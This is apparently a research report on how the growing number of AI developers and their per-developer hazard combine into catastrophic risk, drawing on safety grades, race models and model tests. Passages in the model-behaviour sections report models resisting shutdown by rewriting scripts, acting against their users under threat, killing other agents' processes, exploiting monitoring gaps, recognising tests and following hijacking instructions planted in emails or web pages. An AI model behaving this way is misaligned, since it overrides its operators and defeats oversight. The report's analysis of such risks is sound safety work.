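How much N grows when a model gets cheaper depends on how many organisations have budgets of each size. Suppose that the number able to spend at least C dollars on one training run follows a power law:

N(C) = k × C^(−α)

The constant k sets the overall scale, and α measures how quickly the number of organisations that can afford a capability falls as its cost rises. If the cost falls by a factor of f, the number of organisations that could build it rises by a factor of f^α.

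As an invented example, ten organisations can afford a $1 billion run. If the cost of the same capability later falls 100-fold to $10 million, the number of possible builders grows 100-fold to 1,000 at α = 1, but only 10-fold to 100 at α = 0.5. When α is small, many of the organisations that can afford the lower price could already afford the higher one. The earlier example, with budgets from $10 billion down to $10 million, had an α of about 1.

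The next table applies this to the yearly cost declines estimated above and shows how much average p would have to fall each year to meet the break-even condition. The results are illustrative because the true α is unknown and the calculation keeps budgets fixed.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Growth in N at α = 0.5 | Fall in average p needed | Growth in N at α = 1 | Fall in average p needed |
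|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 42% | 3-fold | 67% |
| 15-fold | 3.9-fold | 74% | 15-fold | 93% |
| 75-fold | 8.7-fold | 88% | 75-fold | 99% |

To estimate α precisely, researchers would need to know the most that each of many organisations, including those with small budgets, could spend on a single training run. Companies rarely disclose this, so counts of models are a crude substitute. In spring 2025 there were about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold therefore gives about 11 times as many models, which implies an α of about 0.5.

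The estimate of α could be too high or too low. Small models are easier to overlook, so there are probably more of them than were counted, which would raise α. But some developers release many small models, so counting organisations instead of models would lower it. About 30 models are above 10^25 and 2 are above 10^26, which implies an α of about 1.2, though two models are too few to rely on.

### Why being able to pay isn't enough

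The formula counts everyone who could afford to train a model, but most of them never will. One obstacle is that newcomers have to compete with very rich employers for skilled researchers. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Developers also need to do their own research, even when they can learn from published methods. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, still use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Good training data is also expensive, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on it.

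Even developers with money may struggle to get chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI dropping its video model Sora partly to free up computing power, and Anthropic metering customers' use at peak hours. Chinese developers also face American export controls on advanced chips, although some chips still get through. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a pattern in trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

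Lack of motive probably rules out more organisations than any other factor. Thousands of companies could spend $10 million on training a model, but few have a reason to when they can rent a better one or download one free. The income from training one is also uncertain. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Governments have other motives, such as military power, and may train models in secret, so some of the most worrying actors could be missing from public counts.

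These obstacles make the growth rates in the table too high for most kinds of organisation, while rising AI budgets have the opposite effect. The forecasts of model counts, at 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, leave out improvements in software. The illustrative calculation, with α at 0.5 and a 15-fold yearly fall in cost, includes those improvements but not the obstacles, and gives 3.9-fold growth a year. A reasonable guess for organisations that train their own models is that N at a fixed capability grows 1.6-fold to 4-fold a year. To offset that growth, average p would have to fall by 38% to 75% a year.

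### How an open release changes the count

That range describes a fairly smooth trend, but N jumps when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model from that day.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 developers can train a model at some dangerous level and that 2,000 organisations have hardware that could run it. When the first of the 20 releases its weights, N, the number of capable developers, goes from 20 to about 2,000. A second release of equal quality adds almost nobody. A smaller model with the same abilities would raise N again, because more people have the machines to run it.

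Each newcomer may add less hazard than each original developer did. Those who run the released model unchanged contribute only what Gan calls state hazard, so average p could drop sharply at release. But average p would have to drop by a factor of 100 to keep the aggregate hazard the same, and some of the 2,000 would retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

One release can add more capable actors than years of falling costs, so N depends heavily on the decisions of a few companies, and those decisions change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first, and to release open versions eventually. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with open ones, while Alibaba has recently shown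 signs of keeping more of its models closed.

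## How careful the least careful developers are, and how fast that is changing

If the number of capable developers grows 1.6-fold to 4-fold a year, the average hazard per developer, p, has to fall by 38% to 75% a year to keep the total hazard from rising. Measuring p is much harder than counting developers, and nobody has done it, so the evidence has to come from things that probably correlate with p, such as how developers organise their safety work and how their models behave in tests. That evidence is thinnest for the least careful developers, whose p matters most.

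### Why nobody can give a figure for p

Gan points out that nobody has measured "in units of hazard" how much the chance of catastrophe drops when a developer does more safety research. Amodei has argued that current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they used to. Gan finds this encouraging but notes that regulators would need an actual figure.

Stuart Russell, quoted by Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, complains that some company leaders admit the risk of losing control could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. He wants proof that they can cut it to one in a hundred million a year, in line with the requirement for nuclear reactors. At that level, a million developers would together pose a risk of only 1% a year. If each developer had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, seven developers would make one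 more likely than not. The leaders' guesses differ by more than a factor of three, so they don't help determine whether p fell by a third or by three quarters last year.

Outsiders may be getting less information about how AI companies build and release their models. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers ask companies to report on these practices. Of the companies they contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to draft the 2025 ones for them.

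### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies on safety four times since late 2024. For the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and questionnaire answers. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Seven experts, among them Russell, gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged each company's grades into a score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

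The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the July and December editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The averages in the last two rows cover companies that appear in all four editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
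| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind* | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| *Average of Meta, Zhipu and xAI* | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

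Anthropic's latest score is a C+, the highest grade any company has received. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The lowest-scoring developers have hardly improved. Meta, Zhipu and xAI together improved until December 2025, then lost more than half of that gain. The three leaders gained much more, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.83 to 1.37 points, an increase of about half a letter grade. Most of the increase came in early 2025, when the leaders improved quickly. The leaders have since levelled off, and the gap has widened further because Zhipu and xAI slipped back.

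The full report of the December 2025 *AI Safety Index* noted promising steps among the lower five companies that might close the gap by the next edition. Meta had a new safety framework, and Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. By July 2026 Meta's score had risen, but the other four companies' scores had fallen.

New entrants have also lowered the scores at the bottom. Every edition after the first added one company, and each time the newcomer came last. The average for the companies below the top three was 0.84 in the first edition and 0.75 in the latest. The same thing happened in the earlier invented example, where the average p rose because newcomers joined the careless group. But the institute doesn't choose companies at random. It wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral's arrival is weak evidence of how careful a typical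 newcomer is.

Existential safety is the domain most closely related to misalignment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, its monitoring of its own models during internal use, and its safety research. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grade, a D+. Google DeepMind had a D, and the other six companies had an F. The grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three of the six companies with an F were the same in the first edition, while OpenAI's has risen from a D−. So the improvement in the leaders' overall scores came mostly from other domains. One reviewer judged Anthropic's plan for avoiding a loss of control "sensible but entirely inadequate".

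### How far to trust the grades

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI didn't answer the 2026 questionnaire. Some of the fall in xAI's grade could therefore reflect its failure to answer. But its F for current harms came from reported incidents, and reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

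Statements by a company's leaders are an even weaker guide to how careful it is than its documents. Zhipu's chief executive signed a 2025 call to ban superintelligence until people can control it, yet the company still has not published a safety framework and has an F for existential safety. Four of the leading companies have also weakened earlier pledges to pause.

xAI's grade also bears on the objection that careless developers will be too weak to matter. The company is among the five leaders in computing power by Epoch AI's estimates, so a developer can clearly be near the front in resources and near the back in safety.

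The biggest gap in the Index is the companies it leaves out. It covers nine of the 19 developers on the earlier rough list of those near the frontier. The other ten include Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The Index also doesn't grade people who download and modify such models. The least careful capable actors are probably in these ungraded groups, so the grades are more likely to overstate the lowest level of care than to understate it.

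Even a complete and accurate record of developers' safety practices wouldn't be enough to calculate p, the risk per developer. A company whose safety grade rises from an F to a D might have halved its risk, or it might only have published a document describing what it already did.

### How models from different developers behave

Testing many models on the same scenarios measures developers' care more directly. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses 35 scenarios to test for agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the people it works for, for instance to protect itself. The full scenarios combine a threat with an opportunity to misbehave. Of the ten leading models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, misbehaving 62% of the time on average and 85% of the time under the worst conditions. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 55%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved.

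Google DeepMind ranks third of nine in the Safety Index, so a fairly good grade for company practices doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. Claude's result is more encouraging for followers, because it shows that developers can train this behaviour almost entirely out of a capable model, at least as far as the test can detect.

Hardly any model misbehaved when the threat and the opportunity were both missing. A careful operator can therefore avoid giving an agent both a reason to resist and the means to do so, but a careless one won't think to do this. Reading a model's reasoning is not a complete safeguard either. Gemini 3 Flash laid out its full strategic reasoning in only 30% of its responses, but misbehaved in more than half.

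The results just described include no models from the followers in the Safety Index's lower group, so evidence about them has to come from tests of Chinese open-weight models. The most detailed is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the tests, but Concordia agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no say in the findings.

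In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro without guardrails (filters that a provider runs around a model) rewrote its shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. Anyone who downloads the model runs it without guardrails unless they build their own.

The 40% is evidence about the model's tendencies, not the chance of a catastrophe. Concordia also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, so a model that escapes shutdown today can't do much afterwards. The same tendencies could become dangerous if the same training practices produced a much more capable system. Concordia adds that DeepSeek's model was less capable in dangerous areas than the best open and closed models, but that this doesn't make its deployment less risky.

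Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, got a similar number from a different model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which it tested in October 2026. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs when it had only been warned that it would be stopped. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 2% to 2.6% of runs. In some runs it also killed other agents' processes to free up memory for itself.

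One sentence in the instructions therefore cut the behaviour at least fifteenfold. This suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle, which is less alarming than a lasting desire to survive. It is still a form of misalignment, because nobody asked the model to disable anything. The behaviour can also depend heavily on who runs the model. If two companies deployed the same model, the one that left out that sentence would have a system that resists shutdown at least fifteen times as often.

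Both results may be skewed by the test conditions. Concordia often saw signs that DeepSeek's model recognised it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown resistance and agentic misalignment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the test as a game and behave worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the measured ones.

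### Signs of improvement between versions

For the break-even condition, how much the least careful developers change from year to year matters more than how careful they are now, but the evidence on that change is poor. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an essay introducing Concordia's platform for comparing models from 15 developers, companies' assessments of their own models follow no common standard, and one-off outside tests don't track changes over time.

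Both tests of DeepSeek's models found improvements over earlier versions. Concordia found that V4 Pro was substantially safer than its predecessor, which DeepSeek had released only months earlier. For example, the newer model was much more likely to avoid trying to persuade people on harmful subjects, though it still did worse on this than the models from other companies. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun found stronger safety controls in V4.1-Flash than in earlier models, but that it still tended to exploit gaps in monitoring and to follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

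At least one company that failed the Safety Index in July 2026 was releasing safer models by the autumn. This gives some support to the view that safety spreads along with capability. But DeepSeek is among the most closely watched followers, and it chose to pay for an outside test, which developers who would do badly are less likely to do.

### What happens to safeguards after a download

Government testers have tested the safeguards on open-weight models mostly by asking the models for help with hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards did little to stop them from helping. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but its refusals didn't persist.

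In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write working attacks on software or from carrying out offensive operations in a simulated network. The testers compared it with American models whose outer safeguards they had switched off to measure what those models could do. The public versions of those models have the safeguards on.

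An earlier CAISI study, from September 2025, tested agent hijacking, which is closer to misalignment. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. CAISI found DeepSeek's models of that time far more susceptible to this than leading American models. A hijacked agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, although it isn't pursuing a goal of its own. A developer that leaves this weakness unfixed has probably left others.

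Helping with a hack on request is misuse, and even a perfectly aligned model might do it. The results still matter for p because the same protections guard against both misuse and misalignment. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can monitor the model, add filters, cut off particular users and withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer permanently gives up all of these options when it publishes the weights. The main protection left is training the model to refuse, which people with the weights can often easily reverse.

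Suppose a developer discovers a year after release that its model behaves deceptively in rare situations. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it overnight. If people have downloaded it, the state hazard continues for as long as anyone runs the old version.

Researchers are working on protections that would still work after a model is released. One idea is to remove dangerous material, such as detailed virology, from the training data, so that the model has no hidden skill for later users to recover. Another is to train a model so that the capabilities its developer removed are hard to restore with further training. AISI describes open problems in training, safeguarding, auditing and access. It concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

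Such methods suit misuse better than misalignment. A developer can leave virology out of the training data because it knows in advance what to exclude, but an unintended goal doesn't come from a distinct part of the data that could be removed. A downloader who trains the model further can also introduce a new fault that the original developer had no chance to prevent.

### DeepSeek's release policy

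DeepSeek published rules for its own releases on 3 December 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute had listed it among four companies without a published safety framework and urged it to write one. The 12-page document covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it sorts unreleased models into three tiers:

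- *L1* models are less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may release their weights once they pass a safety assessment.
- *L2* models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need further analysis, measures to reduce the risk and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- *L3* models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek will release their weights only if it can document a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its "red lines", and the committee has to approve.

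DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for each kind of risk, so a model could be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. If it intends to release a model as open weights, it also tests the model without the safeguards of its own service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. Concordia's testers got the 40% figure under the same conditions. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model needs separate approvals for release as an online service and for download.

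DeepSeek's policy also treats misalignment as a serious concern, separate from ability. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese business news report, the policy distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is inclined to. The two halves of Concordia's result on shutdown differ in the same way.

The tiers compare a model with other models, so they set no fixed level of capability at which DeepSeek would have to stop. The line between L1 and L2 moves up whenever any company releases a stronger open-weight model, so a model that would need the committee's approval this month might not need it next year. If several developers adopted the same rule, each could release models just below the line, and one bolder company could keep raising it for all of them.

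There is a good argument for comparing models in this way when assessing the risk of misuse. If an equally capable model is already available for download, a second one gives almost nobody a new ability. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because an equally capable new model can have faults that the existing one lacks, and everyone who switches to it takes on those faults. DeepSeek still requires a safety assessment for L1 models, so the remaining risk depends heavily on how thorough that assessment is.

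The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Several members will therefore come from teams whose work a delayed release would hurt. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. Liu doubts that companies in such a competitive market will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety and commercial interests conflict.

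Despite these weaknesses, the policy is better evidence of change among the least careful developers than anything in the grades. DeepSeek went from no framework to a published one within five months, while still releasing open-weight models. The policy will face its first real test when DeepSeek has an L3 model that its engineers want to release.

### What followers can take from published work

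The red lines in DeepSeek's policy refer to categories in a framework that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already published. A small developer could borrow the same categories, run the same public tests and write a similar document in a few weeks. A framework of this kind at least gives a developer's cautious employees something to cite.

Training methods are available too. The ones that Anthropic's AI agents found need so few examples that almost anyone able to train a model could use them. Other published methods are less reliable when newcomers use them. For example, safety training made one of Tang and Yen's models less careful.

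A follower is also likely to judge its success by published tests, because it lacks the resources to design its own. Training against a known test can teach a model to pass that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, especially if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose a method removes 90% of a model's bad behaviour in the kinds of situation that the public tests cover, and none elsewhere. If those situations account for half of the hazard, the developer sees a 90% improvement but its p falls by only 45%. Repeating the method the next year would remove at most another 5% of the original hazard, because that is all that remains in the situations it reaches.

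Followers that copy the leaders' safety practices will have the same gaps. In the Safety Index, one reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Another thought alignment inadequate as a main strategy, since some of the worst harms so far came from chatbots that went along too readily with disturbed users. If the reviewers are right, a follower could adopt all the leaders' safety practices and still have a p well above what safety requires.

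Some developers adopt no safety methods. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. Better methods alone are unlikely to change how such a company behaves.

### Setting the two rates side by side

The grades and tests don't give a defensible estimate of how fast p changes each year. The only explicit rate comes from an assumption in Gan's model of the race between AI companies, in which safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and a developer's hazard at any given level of capability is proportional to e^(−S). A company that spends 5% of its compute on safety research adds about 1.03 to S each year. This multiplies its hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, so at a fixed level of capability its p falls by about 64% a year.

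Spending more or less on safety changes the speed of learning. Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute, s, that goes to safety research:

yearly gain in S = 1.03 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%))

Compared with a developer that spends 5% on safety research, one that spends nothing therefore learns half as fast, and one that spends 20% learns only 1.5 times as fast. The last column of the table below gives the yearly growth in the number of developers, N, that would cancel the fall in p if every developer spent the share in that row.

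| Share of compute spent on safety research | p after one year, relative to the start | Yearly fall in p | Growth in N that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 40% | 1.7-fold |
| 5% | 0.36 | 64% | 2.8-fold |
| 20% | 0.21 | 79% | 4.7-fold |

In the model, if every developer spent 20% of their compute on safety, the aggregate hazard would fall for any growth in N from 1.6-fold to 4-fold a year. If they all spent 5%, it would fall at 1.6-fold growth but rise at 4-fold. If they spent nothing, it would barely fall at 1.6-fold growth and would more than double every year at 4-fold.

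These numbers are weak evidence, because Gan set the speed of learning so that a twelve-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The assumption that half of the learning happens without deliberate effort probably overstates how much careless developers learn. It might hold for a company whose engineers pick up safety knowledge from ordinary work and published papers, but it seems less likely to hold for someone who downloads a model and never updates it.

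The falls in p also hold only at a fixed level of capability. A company that keeps building stronger models can become more dangerous even as its safety knowledge grows. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when capability grows fastest. So a frontier developer could meet the 64% rate at a fixed level of capability and still add more risk every month.

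A small group that never improves would eventually account for most of the aggregate hazard. Suppose N grows at the slowest rate, 1.6-fold a year, and four fifths of developers cut their hazard by 64% a year while the remaining fifth stay as they are. If all start with the same p and the proportions don't change, the aggregate hazard falls by about 23% over the first two years, is almost back to its starting level after three, and is 40% above it after four. By then the fifth that don't improve account for about 94% of the total, and the hazard grows about 1.6-fold a year however much the others improve.

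An open release of a dangerous model would upset the comparison much faster. In the invented example earlier, one such release raised N from 20 to 2,000. To offset that, p would have to fall a hundredfold, which would take about four and a half years if it fell 64% a year and about nine if it fell 40% a year. It would take less time if each downloader added less hazard than each original developer, but nobody has measured how much less.

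## Whether one developer's risk depends on the others

The break-even condition multiplies the yearly growth in N by the yearly fall in average p, which assumes that neither affects the other. But a new developer may change how its rivals behave. If N doubled and the extra competition made every developer a quarter more dangerous, the aggregate hazard would rise 2.5-fold instead of doubling. Developers may also share flaws that make many of them fail at once.

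### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how competition makes developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each of the n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
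3. Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' "enmity", which runs from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so a team can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

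Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk d of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain, d × s × e/μ, equals the cost, d/n, which gives

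s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. The next table shows the chance of disaster, 1 − s, when enmity is at its maximum.

| Importance of skill (μ) | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |

Only one team ever deploys its AI in this model, so N doesn't multiply p. Extra teams raise the danger only by making the winner less careful, even though every team understands the risk. Because the enmity between teams, e, and the number of teams, n, appear only as a product, halving either reduces the danger by the same amount.

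Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if each team knows its own, because a team that knows it is weak drops its precautions. Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

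### The hurdle for one more month of delay

In Gan's model of the race between AI companies, each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. A higher share brings the company sooner to the end of the dangerous period, when AI surpasses human scientists, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to grow.

Gan calls the benefit of delay the "value of a month", V. It is the amount by which one more month lowers the cumulative hazard. Three things decide whether a company accepts that month:

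- *Shared hazard.* Because the baseline splits a fixed total hazard among the companies, a company that slows down alone produces only V/N.
- *Impatience.* Profits that arrive a month later are worth slightly less, by r = 0.25%.
- *The contest for a prize.* One company wins commercial leadership, and arriving early improves its odds. The number κ measures by how much. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the prize makes up a fraction π of everything the companies stand to gain, a month's delay costs each of them κ(N − 1)π/N.

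The company accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three companies and a prize worth half of the total, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, so a company will delay by a month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A common rule binding all three would face a hurdle of only r, or 0.25%, because slowing down together doesn't change any company's odds of winning. The hurdle is 5.0% with two companies and 10.6% with four, so each company becomes less willing to delay as rivals join.

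| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
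| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These results are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75% for three companies is an input, and Gan chose κ so that three companies would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The 6% depends on capability research almost stopping for nearly six years while safety research continues, and on the danger ending once AI surpasses human scientists. It also depends heavily on the assumed learning rate, which cuts the hazard at any given capability to 36% of its level within a year. If safety research produced no learning, a delay would only prolong the exposure, so no company would choose one and no common rule would require one.

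The risk that racing adds also depends on the starting probability. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the 50% research share.

The effect of the number of companies (N) on each company's risk (p) also differs between two versions of the model. In the baseline, a third company adds no danger of its own, but the cumulative hazard rises from 0.76 to 1.39 because every company speeds up. In Gan's other version, where each company brings its own hazard, the same formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five companies. The pressure to race then hardly depends on the number of companies, and the total risk rises mainly because there are more of them.

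### How rivals respond to safety gains and restraint

Better safety research can also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. An estimate of how much a new safety method lowers p is therefore too optimistic if it ignores how much developers will speed up in response.

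Gan finds that full and immediate publication of capability findings would remove the incentive to race. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a company's odds of winning the prize. Each company's research would also move everyone forward, so each would take the whole hazard into account and slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race.

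Gan leaves out foreign rivals, and the model does not include outsiders who would use the published findings. Publication might therefore lower p among the leading companies and raise N elsewhere. The earlier example of an open release, in which N jumped from 20 to 2,000, shows how large the increase in N could be.

If one of three companies slows alone to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a rule for all three would bring. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the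 three researchers work.

Gan's analysis suggests that when one of N companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. That threshold is three times with three companies and 15 times with five, so rivals are less likely to follow one company's example in a crowded race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan that extra companies make the race more dangerous, because every company then shifts more of its resources from safety to speed. They find that above a critical number of companies, firms keep racing even though they expect to end up worse off. A catastrophe would hurt a company as much if it dropped out as if it kept racing, so it may as well try to win. When few companies are racing, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they can then invest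 in safety as well as speed. A publicly funded project that put safety above speed could also make private competitors more cautious, so a new entrant doesn't always raise the others' p.

### When companies can watch and react

The companies in Gan's model choose a speed once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment and in society's preparations, rises steadily. A disaster ends both firms' profits and can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The firm that is behind adds no danger until it takes the lead.

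Suppose both firms' profits grow 10% a year if they race and 6% a year if they pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold. Both are better off pacing if racing carries a constant hazard above 4% a year, but they might race anyway if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

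So a high enough danger can make selfish companies careful, provided their leaders believe in it. The result is therefore less reassuring about the least careful developers, some of whose leaders dismiss the risk.

Secrecy makes restraint harder here, because a company can build a large lead before its rivals notice if they see only the models it has released. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and can't punish a rival for speeding up. AI companies adjust their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's version is probably closer to reality.

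People who want their country to race often assume a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0. They reject the assumption that the other side is certain to race, and point out that a country can influence its rival's choice, for example by offering to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh's middle case supports them, because each firm's best choice in that case depends on what it expects the other to do.

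Experimental evidence suggests that latecomers are more likely to develop AI unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. The players were volunteers in a game, not company executives, but most new developers do start from behind.

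The race models don't apply to every newcomer, though. Someone who downloads a model to run at home isn't competing for commercial leadership, so they give the leading companies little reason to hurry. A rise in N should therefore affect p most when the newcomer is a company close to the frontier. If N rises because there are more followers while the leading group shrinks, competition among the leaders could ease.

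### What the companies did in 2026

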